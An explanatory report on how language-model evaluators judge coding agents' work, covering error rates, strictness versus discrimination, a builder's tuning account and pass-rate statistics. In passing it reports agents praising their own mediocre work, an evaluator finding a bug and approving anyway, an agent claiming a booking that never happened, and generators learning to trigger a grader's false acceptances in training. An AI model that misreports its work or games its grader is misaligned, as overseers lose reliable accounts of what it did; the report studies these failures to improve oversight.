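# How strictly AI evaluators judge the work of coding agents

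## How one model judges another model's code

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by itself, reading a project's files, editing them and running commands until it reports that the task is done. Automated tests partly establish whether the code is right, and colleagues have traditionally checked the rest by reading each change before it joins the project. Many developers now hand some of this reading to a second language model. The model that writes the code is the *generator*, and the *evaluator* is a separate model, or a separate session of the same model, that judges that code. Using a language model to judge output is called "LLM-as-a-judge". *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that such an evaluation inherits the biases and failings of the judging model.

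Teams use AI evaluators mainly because of the volume of code to review. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and then surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Developers there said that changes were too many and too large for reviewers to keep up with, and that fatigue led to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI for review had no less trouble keeping up than those who did not. This is a correlation from one company, but it is consistent with the worry that an AI verdict saves little time if a person has to check it from scratch.

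### From task to verdict

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a coding agent to make the site reject a coupon once its expiry date has passed. The agent edits the function that applies discounts so that it refuses a coupon if `expiry <= today`. It writes two tests, one with a coupon that expired last month and one with a coupon valid until next year. Both pass, and the agent reports success.

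The code is wrong because a coupon marked 31 May should still work that day, but `<=` makes it fail. An evaluator that has the task and the patch (the lines added and removed) can find the mistake by working through the boundary case, which neither test covers. It then rejects the patch and explains that the coupon fails on its last valid day.

Google's coding agent Jules handles rejections similarly. *Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) describes a critic that reads the finished patch and its description in a single pass, flags faults without repairing them, and returns them to the generator. The generator revises the patch and the critic reviews it again, until the critic finds no more faults. One sample message would fit the coupon patch: "Output matches expected cases but fails on unseen inputs." In the coupon example, the generator then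 changes `<=` to `<`, the evaluator accepts the patch, and the owner gets the code.

If the evaluator had accepted the first patch, the loop would have ended and the shop would have rejected valid coupons until a customer complained. The evaluator could also have rejected the corrected patch, for example because it lacked a check on malformed dates that the task didn't require. That would have wasted a round and, worse, told the generator to change working code.

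In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six models review short Python and Java programs. Whenever a model rejected a program labeled "correct" and proposed a fix, Farrag ran the fix. Of 406 fixes, 71 (17.5%) failed the tests or did not run. Some of the programs labeled "correct" had real defects, and excluding them raised the share to 35 of 121 (28.9%). The reviewer made each fix in a single attempt, so the rate could well be different in a working loop, where the generator responds to the criticism.

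### Gate, commenter, grader

The evaluator in the coupon story is a gate, meaning that its verdict decides whether work continues. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a gate of this kind in its `/goal` command. The user writes a condition that defines when the work is finished. After each turn, a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation so far, and returns "not yet met", "met" or "impossible" with a short reason. "Not yet met" starts another turn, with the reason as guidance, and either of the other verdicts ends the work. A gate's worst error is usually accepting defective code, because the work then stops and perhaps nobody checks it again. A mistaken rejection usually does less harm, since it leads to another round of work and some risk to good code. But it can be the worse error if rounds are expensive, or if the generator cannot satisfy a mistaken objection and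 the loop continues without progress.

Other evaluators, often called reviewers, only comment. They read a pull request (a proposed change that awaits a decision) and attach remarks to particular lines, and a person decides whether to accept the change. Anthropic's Code Review service, for example, tags each finding by severity and neither approves nor blocks the change. False alarms are probably more harmful than missed defects here, because each one takes up a developer's attention, while a human reader may still catch a missed defect. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 Python projects and read 470 discussions of comments that developers had left unresolved. The most common reasons for leaving comments unresolved were that the suggestion was incorrect or that the developer had chosen the design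 deliberately. The researchers warn that wrong suggestions can undermine trust, and a developer who has stopped trusting the comments will skip the good ones too. However, a human can catch what the AI misses only by reading the change carefully, and the tired reviewers whom Newman and colleagues describe make that doubtful.

A change of settings can also let an AI reviewer that used to only comment help decide whether code is merged. By default, GitHub's Copilot reviewer leaves comments that do not count towards the approvals a project requires. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let it submit approvals that do count, and can limit this to chosen file paths. If they do, one fewer person may check the code for defects that Copilot misses.

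As a grader, the evaluator scores work in bulk. It may choose the best of several attempts, produce a benchmark result, or supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making rewarded behavior more likely. False acceptances can do the most damage in training. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty graders and found that random errors mostly slow learning down. A false acceptance that the generator can learn to trigger is more dangerous, because training then reinforces the trick and performance can stall or collapse.

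Gupta and Joshi also report that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections when graders are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but this finding is less certain. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training runs with deliberately added errors of both kinds. Peak reward on unit tests was 0.896 when the grader rejected half of the correct answers and accepted 5% of the wrong ones, and 0.878 when the two rates were swapped. The runs used a single random seed, and the paper does not conclude from such differences that either kind of error is generally preferable.

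A grader distorts a benchmark score when it accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example of wrongful rejection. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results, partly because a rigid grader marked "96.12" wrong when it required "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after the grading and tasks were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive setup.

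### What the evaluator sees and what it returns

An evaluator that sees only the changed lines can catch the `<=` in the coupon patch, but it would need the rest of the repository to discover that the shop stores expiry dates in universal time while `today` follows the server's local clock. Anthropic's Code Review gives its agents the full codebase along with the change, and checks each candidate finding against how the code actually behaves before posting it.

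Test results are another kind of evidence, but they may add less than hoped. When Farrag's reviewers also saw the results of running the examples printed in the task, they rejected correct programs 1.5 percentage points less often and accepted buggy ones 0.5 points less often. After disputed labels were settled by checking the written requirements, the drop in rejections of correct programs shrank to 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Printed examples are perhaps the cases a program is least likely to get wrong.

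Some evaluators use the running program. In a build loop that Anthropic describes, the evaluator clicks through the finished application in a browser. For the coupon task, it would enter a coupon that expires today and check the price. The `/goal` evaluator, by contrast, runs no commands and opens no files. It judges only from the conversation, which may not match what actually happened. Anthropic distinguishes the *transcript*, the record of what an agent did and said, from the *outcome*, the state of things afterwards. For example, an agent may report that it booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

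The verdict can take several forms. The simplest is yes or no, which can also be turned into a score. In *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025), a model reads the full record of an agent's attempt and answers YES or NO. The score is the probability the model gave to YES divided by the combined probability it gave to YES and NO, so it falls between 0 and 1. Other evaluators mark each criterion in a rubric separately or return a list of faults. Some of those catalogued in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) compare two programs or rank several, which is enough to choose the best attempt but doesn't show whether it is any good.

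Builders often combine these forms of grading. Anthropic sketches a task in which an agent must fix a login that lets people in with an empty password. Two tests check that the system rejects empty and missing passwords, a model grades code quality against a rubric, scanning tools look for known kinds of error, and a final check confirms the security log recorded a blocked attempt. The builder can require every check to pass, or add up weighted scores and set a threshold.

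*Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that verdicts on code change with the judging model, the task format and the prompt wording. An error rate therefore applies to the whole setup, and it is risky to quote it as a property of the model alone.

### Stricter is not the same as better

Measuring an evaluator's errors requires a *reference verdict*, an answer more trusted than the evaluator's, such as a test result, an expert's judgement or an audited label. Four quantities then describe the results. The *share correct* (q) is the proportion of submissions that are correct, and the *pass rate* (a) is the proportion that the evaluator accepts. The *false acceptance rate* (f) is the proportion of defective submissions that it accepts, and the *false rejection rate* (r) is the proportion of correct submissions that it rejects.

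*Strictness* is how much evidence of correctness the evaluator requires before it accepts code. More strictness lowers f and raises r. *Discrimination* is how well the evaluator tells correct code from defective code, however strict it is. The invented figures below show the difference for 100 submissions, 80 correct and 20 defective.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator A, made stricter | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|
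| Correct code accepted | 76 | 60 | 76 |
| Correct code rejected | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Defective code accepted | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Defective code rejected | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Pass rate (a) | 86% | 66% | 78% |
| False acceptance rate (f) | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| False rejection rate (r) | 5% | 25% | 5% |
| Wrong verdicts | 14 | 26 | 6 |

When evaluator A is made stricter, it stops four more defects but also rejects sixteen more pieces of good code. The change is worthwhile only if a missed defect does more than four times as much harm as a needless rejection. Mistaken rejections rise from 4 of 14 to 20 of 34, so a generator that acts on every rejection will spend most of its repairs on code that was fine. Evaluator B stops more defects than either version of A and rejects no more good code than the lenient version. It is better at telling good code from defective code, which adjusting A's strictness alone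 would not have achieved.

Youden's index, J = 1 − f − r, is a common summary of discrimination. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Here, A scores 0.45 at both settings and B scores 0.85. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) applies the index to noisy rewards in training. In real evaluators, J can shift somewhat with strictness, so for evaluators that give scores, Shum and colleagues use the AUC (area under the curve), which covers every possible threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct submission scores higher than a randomly chosen defective one.

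In Farrag's experiment, asking reviewers to explain their verdict and propose a fix, instead of just answering yes or no, made them stricter but caught very few additional bugs. False rejection rose from 3.7% to 5.9% on the most carefully checked labels, while false acceptance fell from 1.0% to 0.8%. If 10 of every 100 programs are buggy, that means about two more good programs rejected per 100 submissions and roughly one more bug caught per 5,000. The longer prompt was also useful for repairing code. When reviewers correctly rejected a buggy program, their fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time.

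Sources use the term "false positive" in opposite senses. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) uses it to mean accepting buggy code, while Anthropic's guide to Code Review uses it to mean a complaint about code that has nothing wrong with it. The guide also describes an effort setting that works much like a strictness control. At low effort, the review reports only its most confident findings, with fewer false positives, and higher settings widen the coverage.

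### Two meanings of calibration

Builders use "calibrating an evaluator" to mean adjusting it until its verdicts match a trusted reference. Anthropic, for example, recommends calibrating model graders closely against human experts. Statisticians call scores calibrated when they match actual frequencies, so about 80% of the submissions that an evaluator rates 80% likely to be correct should be correct. This property is called *probability calibration* to distinguish it from the builders' sense. Shum and colleagues illustrate its absence with a score of 0.9 on work that is correct only 60% of the time.

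An evaluator can have either kind of calibration without the other. If it gave every submission in the table a score of 0.8, its probability calibration would be perfect, because 80 of the 100 are correct, but the scores would be useless for telling correct submissions from defective ones. If it instead gave 0.51 to every correct submission and 0.49 to every defective one, its verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 would match the reference every time, but the scores would be badly wrong as probabilities.

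Inaccurate probabilities may not matter much when a grader only accepts or rejects code, but they can matter a great deal when its score is used as the training reward. Shum and colleagues compared two graders that were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When each was used as the reward in training, one led to steady improvement and the other to collapse. The grader that led to collapse had three times the calibration error, but its AUC was also 0.095 lower, so the comparison doesn't show which weakness was responsible.

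## A builder's account of tuning an evaluator

For builders, calibrating an evaluator mostly means reading its verdicts and changing its instructions. In March 2026 Anthropic published *Harness design for long-running application development*, a detailed account of this work by its engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran. A *harness* is the software around a model that supplies its instructions and tools and determines which step comes next. Rajasekaran's harness builds a whole web application from a request of one to four sentences. It runs Claude in three roles: a planner expands the request into a product specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator tries out the result.

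### One sprint

The harness divides the build into *sprints*, in which the generator works on one feature at a time. The planner deliberately leaves technical detail out of the specification, because an early mistake there would carry through everything built on it. This makes the feature descriptions too broad for an evaluator to test, so each sprint starts with a contract that defines "done". The generator proposes what it will build and how to check that it works, and the evaluator reviews the proposal. In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk on the same harness, Rajasekaran's colleagues Prabaker and Wilson (2026) say that the evaluator challenges excessive scope, weak tests and missing edge cases. The two agents exchange files until they agree, and the generator writes code only after that.

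Rajasekaran's main example is a program for making retro video games, with a level editor, an editor for the images of characters and objects, and a mode for playing the result. The contract for the third sprint, which covered the level editor, had 27 criteria. One of the published example criteria requires a tool that fills a rectangle with a chosen tile when the user drags the mouse across it.

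Once the generator has built the feature and reviewed its own work, the evaluator opens the running application with Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser. It clicks through the program as a user would and checks the server's responses and the database contents. When it tried the rectangle tool, tiles appeared only where the drag began and ended. The evaluator marked the criterion as failed and reported that the fill function existed but did not run properly when the user released the mouse button.

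The evaluator's report on another criterion, deleting an object from a level, identified the faulty line and included a corrected condition. The delete key worked only if two variables were set, but clicking an object set just one of them. A third bug affected a request to reorder an animation's frames. The server parsed the word "reorder" as a frame number and returned an error. According to Prabaker, the unit tests had not caught this bug.

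The evaluator then grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below its hard threshold, the sprint fails and the generator gets the bug report, so an attractive interface cannot make up for a broken feature. This rule makes the evaluator stricter than any single grade is. If each of the four grades wrongly failed 5% of good sprints, independently of the others, the evaluator would reject about 19% of good sprints. The figure would be lower if the same sprints tended to fail on several grades.

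### Finding the bug and approving anyway

Rajasekaran separated the roles because agents that evaluated their own work praised it confidently, even when a person would have found it mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, which has no definitive test, but agents also misjudged their work on tasks with checkable results.

The separate evaluator was also a language model, and Rajasekaran found it was still inclined to be generous towards the output of language models. But making a separate evaluator sceptical proved "far more tractable" than making a generator critical of its own work. Prabaker compares this to people who can recognize flaws in a painting or a meal without being able to make a better one. The comparison may explain why criticism is easier than construction, but not why a second session of the same model should be easier to make critical than the first, since both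 have the same abilities.

A more likely reason is the difference in what each session has read. Prabaker's team tried giving the evaluator the generator's working record but preferred a structured handover, because the evaluator can pick up the generator's mistaken confidence along with its reasoning. Anthropic's own course, *Give Claude a feedback loop*, gives much the same reason for running a final check in a fresh session. These are builders' impressions, and the experiments on self-leniency later in this report test them more directly.

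"Out of the box, Claude is a poor QA [quality assurance] agent," Rajasekaran writes. Early evaluators found real faults, then decided they were minor and approved the work. They also tested superficially, so they missed subtler bugs. These two failings need different fixes. An evaluator that approves code with a bug it has just found is too lenient, and a firmer instruction about what counts as a failure could correct that. An evaluator that never drags the mouse across the level editor cannot tell whether the rectangle tool works. A firmer instruction might make it reject both working and broken tools, but only more thorough testing would help it tell them apart.

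Rajasekaran tuned the evaluator over several rounds by reading its logs, finding verdicts Rajasekaran disagreed with, and rewriting the prompt to address them. Prabaker advises reading the complete record of a run, since a summary can include a symptom but omit what the agent saw that made a wrong action look reasonable. The team also had Claude scan long records for the point where a run went wrong, but still preferred to read the records themselves. For visual design, Rajasekaran added worked examples with detailed scores to bring the evaluator's scores closer to Rajasekaran's taste and keep them from drifting between rounds.

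Rajasekaran had no target pass rate and stopped tuning when the evaluator's grading seemed reasonable. This was probably wise, because a pass rate depends on the quality of the generator's work as well as the evaluator, while comparing individual verdicts at least shows which ones are wrong.

In every disagreement Rajasekaran describes, the evaluator was too lenient. A builder who corrects only those cases can raise the false rejection rate without noticing. Measuring that rate would require a labeled sample that includes correct work. The tuned evaluator also still fell short of Rajasekaran's own judgement, missing small layout faults and bugs in deeply nested features. In the earlier design experiments, scores generally rose over 5 to 15 rounds of revision, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one.

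### The harness against a single agent

Rajasekaran asked the full harness and a single agent, both using Claude Opus 4.5, to build a game maker. The single agent finished in 20 minutes and cost $9. Its application looked plausible, but the games didn't work. Characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to the keyboard, because the code connecting them to the rest of the game was broken. The harness took six hours and cost $200, and Rajasekaran could play the result. It still had flaws, such as a character that sank into the platform it landed on and a wall too high to jump.

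It is impossible to say how much of this improvement came from the evaluator. The planner had turned one sentence into 16 features over ten sprints, and it had access to a visual design guide. The harness also cost about 22 times as much. A single agent with the planner's specification, or with $200 to spend on checking its own work, might have fixed the keyboard too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends removing one component and holding everything else fixed, and warns that replacing several agents with one on a smaller budget changes two things at once. The wording of the grading criteria also had an effect. In the design experiments, the generator received the criteria too, and its first drafts, produced before any feedback from the evaluator, were noticeably better than those of an unprompted model.

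Rajasekaran was also the only judge of quality and knew which system had built each application. Rajasekaran had tuned the evaluator to agree with their own verdicts, so the two could have missed the same problems. The account describes only two complete applications built with the harness and gives no false acceptance or false rejection rate. The evaluator's scores can't substitute for those rates, since Prabaker says they are not very comparable across products and runs. A case report like this can still establish that a failure happens, such as an evaluator finding a bug and approving the work anyway. It can also show that a tuned evaluator produces bug reports precise enough to check against the code, but it can't establish how often either happens.

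A controlled comparison followed in October 2026. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran seven coding models with and without various kinds of checking, three times per task. They used about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software projects). Without added checking, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. The table gives the average change in percentage points, with cost as a multiple of the unchecked run.

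| Kind of checking | Terminal-Bench: gain | Terminal-Bench: cost | SWE-bench Verified: gain | SWE-bench Verified: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start to check the work | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Same agent, told at the end that its work is rejected | +2.1 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56 |
| Separate critic reports faults, agent repairs them | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

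The critic could run its own checks on the finished work but could not change it. In one task, a model wrote a search pattern for log files, tested it and declared it done. The critic tried a line with the date before the network address and found that the pattern missed it. The model then fixed the pattern.

These results support Rajasekaran's claim that a separate evaluator is worth having, and here it added far less to the cost than it did for the game maker. On SWE-bench Verified, its main advantage over the best self-checking design was lower cost, since the gains were nearly equal. But one inexpensive model, Qwen3.7-Plus, was the critic for all seven generators, so the critic was always a different model from the generator. The experiment therefore can't distinguish the value of a second session from the value of a second model.

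Zhang and colleagues had people compare checked and unchecked results for 18 visual and interactive tasks without knowing which were which. Measured as wins minus losses, results checked by a critic led the unchecked ones by 13.2 to 23.8 points, while results the agent rechecked itself led by only 2.7. Critics that saw only the task and the changes did better on these tasks than critics that also saw the generator's working record, which fits Prabaker's preference for withholding it. On Terminal-Bench, critics that saw the record did better, producing gains of 8.4 and 9.5 points, compared with 5.9 and 6.9 without it. Hiding the generator's reasoning may help more when quality is a matter of judgement than when a test can measure it.

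### When the evaluator becomes overhead

Rajasekaran next tried to make the harness cheaper. Drastic cuts gave worse results and made it hard to tell which parts had mattered, so Rajasekaran began removing one component at a time. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, which could work coherently for longer. Rajasekaran removed the sprints first and kept the evaluator, but had it test the application only after the generator had finished a complete build.

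Rajasekaran tested the simpler harness by asking it to build a browser-based digital audio workstation, a program for composing, recording and mixing music. The run took just under four hours and cost $124.70. After the first build, the evaluator praised the application's looks but reported that several central features were only for show. Users could not drag audio clips along the timeline, and the instruments had no control panels. After the second build, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound.

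The three evaluations together cost $10.39, about 8% of the total. The two rounds of further building that followed the first two evaluations cost another $42.77. An evaluator can therefore add much more to the bill than it costs to run, and a needless rejection can be expensive even when the review is cheap. The evaluator could operate the controls, but it couldn't listen to the music because Claude cannot hear. Prabaker and Wilson report that people who did listen found the music poor.

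With Opus 4.5, the applications were at the limit of what the generator could do well alone, and the evaluator caught significant problems throughout. Opus 4.6 could handle more of this work unaided. Rajasekaran found the evaluator to be "unnecessary overhead" on the tasks the newer model could handle alone, though it still helped with the parts that were difficult for the generator. Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the current model can do reliably alone.

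An evaluator's rejections are also more reliable when more of the submissions are defective. A hypothetical evaluator might accept 10% of defective submissions and reject 5% of good ones. If half of 100 submissions are defective, it stops 45 of them and rejects two or three good ones. If only two are defective, it stops about two and rejects about five good ones, so most of its rejections are mistakes. This assumes that its error rates stay the same as tasks get harder and defects become more common, which is doubtful, because a model may also struggle to judge work that it struggles to do.

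Later evidence from Anthropic mostly fits Rajasekaran's conclusion. In May 2026 the company began selling a similar loop, in which a separate grader checks an agent's work against a rubric the user writes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that agents using it scored up to 10 points higher on task completion than agents in an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and the rubric may account for part of the gain.

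Anthropic's advice for newer models is less consistent. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* tells developers to remove instructions such as "use a subagent to verify", along with separate verification steps left over from older harnesses. According to the guide, the model checks its own work unprompted, and removing the extra steps saves tokens with no loss in quality. But *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends separate verifiers with a fresh context for long runs, because they tend to do better than self-critique. The length and difficulty of the work may explain the difference, but neither guide gives figures to confirm this. A developer with a new model would have to run the same tasks with and without the evaluator, as Rajasekaran did with the sprints.

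## What a pass rate reveals about strictness

A team can't tell from the pass rate alone whether its evaluator is too strict or too lenient. It may suspect leniency if the evaluator passes 95% of submissions, or strictness if it passes 40%, and either suspicion could be right. A target pass rate is still tempting, because every evaluator produces a pass rate as it works and nobody has to supply reference verdicts, but Rajasekaran did not use one.

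### One equation, three unknowns

A share q of all submissions is correct, and the evaluator accepts 1 − r of those. The remaining 1 − q is defective, and the evaluator accepts f of those. The pass rate is the sum:

a = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)f

A team that sees only the pass rate, a, has one equation with three unknowns. Even if the team learns q, the share of submissions that are correct, two unknowns remain. Suppose 70 of every 100 submissions are correct and the evaluator passes 80 of the 100. All three evaluators below fit those figures.

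| | Evaluator X | Evaluator Y | Evaluator Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| False rejection rate (r) | 5% | 0% | 20% |
| False acceptance rate (f) | 45% | 33.3% | 80% |
| Correct code accepted, of 70 | 66.5 | 70 | 56 |
| Defective code accepted, of 30 | 13.5 | 10 | 24 |
| Pass rate (a) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of accepted code that is correct | 83% | 87.5% | 70% |

Y makes as few errors as an evaluator with these figures can. If it passes 80 submissions and only 70 are correct, at least ten of those it passes must be defective. Z passes 80% of correct submissions and 80% of defective ones, so its verdicts are no better than chance at telling them apart.

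The three evaluators differ in how well they tell correct submissions from defective ones, so none is just a stricter version of another. With q and a both fixed, an evaluator that rejects one more correct submission must accept one more defective one to keep the number accepted at 80. So when two evaluators have equal pass rates on the same submissions, the one that rejects more correct submissions also accepts more defective ones. The pass rate doesn't show which evaluator is better.

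The pass rate does rule out some values of r and f, because it is a weighted average of 1 − r and f and must lie between them. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, use this kind of reasoning to exclude impossible error rates for medical tests. If an evaluator does better than chance, a pass rate of 80% means that r is at most 20% and f is at most 80%. Those limits are loose, but one of them becomes useful when the pass rate is very high or very low. For example, such an evaluator with a pass rate of 98% rejects at most 2% of good submissions, however many defects it misses.

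### When the generator improves

Now suppose the team switches to a better generator and q rises to 90%. With the same error rates as before, evaluator X accepts 85.5 correct submissions and 4.5 defective ones out of 100, so its pass rate climbs from 80% to 90%. Its acceptances are now more trustworthy, since 95% of the code it accepts is correct, up from 83%. But someone who saw only the pass rate could easily conclude that X had become more lenient.

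Of every 100 submissions, 90 are correct. If the team forces the pass rate back to 80%, the evaluator must reject at least ten correct submissions, and more if it accepts any defective ones. Before the change, X rejected 4.5 correct submissions per 100.

At q = 90%, X's pass rate equals the share correct, although X accepts almost half of all defective code. Its 4.5 wrongful rejections cancel its 4.5 wrongful acceptances. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that for any imperfect evaluator this balance occurs at q = f/(r + f). The pass rate overstates the share correct below that point and understates it above. A team therefore learns very little about an evaluator from finding that its pass rate matches a known success rate.

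The generator improved by 20 points, but X's pass rate rose by only 10. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) derives the general rule that the difference between two generators' pass rates equals the true difference multiplied by 1 − r − f, which is Youden's index J. X has a J of 0.5, so it halves every difference. Z has a J of 0 and would pass 80% of any generator's work.

This arithmetic assumes that r and f stay the same when the generator changes, and they often don't. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) examined programs that 17 models wrote for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The evaluator was the original tests, and the reference was a much larger set of tests. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, a much stronger one. A plausible reason is that a strong model's wrong programs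 are nearly right and fail only on cases the original tests don't cover.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), an earlier study of the same benchmark, seems to contradict Iyengar's finding. It found that programs that pass the tests are wrong more often if a weaker model wrote them. Both findings can hold, because Iyengar counts wrong programs that pass as a share of all wrong programs, while Stroebl and colleagues count them as a share of all programs that pass. In a hypothetical example, each model writes 100 programs, the weak model gets 10 right and the strong one 90, and the tests accept all correct programs. About 1.4 of the weak model's 90 wrong programs would then pass, which is 12% of its 11.4 passes. About 3.1 of the strong model's 10 wrong programs would pass, which is 3% of its 93.1 passes.

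### Correcting the pass rate

If a team knows r and f, it can solve the equation for the share correct:

q = (a − f) / (1 − r − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade answers. For evaluator X it gives (0.80 − 0.45)/0.50 = 0.70, which is correct. The formula takes the evaluator's error rates as inputs, so it can estimate how good the generator's work is but not how strict the evaluator is.

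The formula gives no answer when r + f = 1, as with Evaluator Z, because the denominator is then zero. Near that point, a small error in the estimate of r or f can change the result greatly. For example, a weak evaluator with r = 20% and f = 70% passes 77% of submissions when 70% are correct. If the team estimates f at 65%, the formula gives 80% correct. At 75% it gives 40%, and at 78% it gives minus 50%. Edwards and colleagues treat an impossible result like this as a sign that the assumed error rates don't fit the data.

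The team usually has to estimate r and f from a sample with reference verdicts, which adds uncertainty. Edwards and colleagues illustrate this with rapid HIV tests. Of 225 pregnant women, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. The false positive rate came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive.

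The formula that Lee and colleagues use for the margin of error also shows when the correction is worth making. Suppose a team has a very large batch of submissions, 70% of them correct, and can get reference verdicts for 200 examples. If it uses 100 correct and 100 defective examples to estimate X's error rates, the 95% margin on q is about 8 points either way. Labeling 200 random submissions from the batch, without using the evaluator, would reduce the margin to about 6 points. With a better evaluator (r = 5%, f = 10%), the correction gives a smaller margin still, about 4 points. With the weak evaluator whose error rates add up to 90%, the margin is 61 points. The correction is most attractive when a team can reuse the same error rates on many batches.

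Reusing error rates is risky when the batches come from different generators. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models grade exam answers by two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, one grader had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. When Fiedler corrected both models' biology scores with shared error rates, the comparison favored the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each generator before trusting a shared correction, though this requires some of the labels that sharing would save.

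### Measuring strictness and discrimination separately

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, gives strictness and discrimination a number each. In this model the evaluator reduces each submission to a single amount of evidence that it is correct, and accepts if the amount exceeds a threshold. Correct submissions tend to produce more evidence than defective ones, but the two bell curves overlap, so no threshold sorts them perfectly. The standard formulas appear in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026). With correct code as the signal, they become:

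d′ = z(1 − r) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(1 − r) + z(f)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(95%) is 1.64. The distance between the centers of the two curves, d′, measures discrimination. The criterion c measures strictness as the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those centers. It is positive for a strict evaluator and negative for a lenient one.

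Evaluator X has a d′ of 1.77 and a c of −0.76, and Z has a d′ of 0. The next table shows how X's results change if the team moves the threshold but keeps d′ fixed, when 70% of submissions are correct.

| | X as it was | Threshold at the midpoint | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion (c) | −0.76 | 0 | +0.76 |
| False rejection rate (r) | 5% | 19% | 45% |
| False acceptance rate (f) | 45% | 19% | 5% |
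| Pass rate (a) | 80% | 62% | 40% |
| Share of accepted code that is correct | 83% | 91% | 96% |
| Youden's index (J) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The pass rate halves with no change in how well the evaluator tells good code from bad. Youden's index (J) rises and falls as the threshold moves, so a higher J after a prompt change could mean only that the threshold is now closer to the midpoint.

Under the model, if the better generator has raised X's pass rate to 90%, moving the threshold to force the rate back to 80% would likely reject about eight more correct submissions and stop about two more defective ones for every 100 submitted.

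These figures are based on bell curves of equal width, which may not describe real evaluators. Testing that assumption requires verdicts at several thresholds, because any single pair of error rates yields some d′ and c. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the signal detection model with unequal widths. It also notes that two LLMs with the same AUC can have very different criteria and so need different remedies.

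Some evidence suggests that instructions mainly move the threshold. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) examined 13 models on safety tasks, where a model must either comply or refuse. The type of system prompt accounted for 29% of the variation in c that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of that in d′. Judging code is a different task, so this only gives a reason to expect the same pattern there. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) predicts that models auditing recommendations should reject more correct work when shown a longer record of the steps behind a recommendation, without necessarily becoming worse at spotting errors.

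Differences in skill among human experts are easy to mistake for differences in strictness. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) studies radiologists who looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Some diagnosed it far more often than others, although their patients were comparable. Those radiologists also tended to miss more cases, which points to weaker skill, because they would have missed fewer if they had only been readier to diagnose. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu estimate that skill can explain 39% of the variation in diagnoses. They also find that less skilled radiologists set a lower threshold for diagnosis, which was a sensible response to their lower skill because missing pneumonia is worse than a false alarm.

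### Choosing a threshold from the costs

How strict an evaluator should be depends on what its mistakes cost. Let C_fa be the cost of a false acceptance and C_fr the cost of a false rejection, and let p be the probability that a particular submission is correct. Accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_fa, and rejecting it has an expected cost of pC_fr. Accepting is cheaper when

p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_fr)

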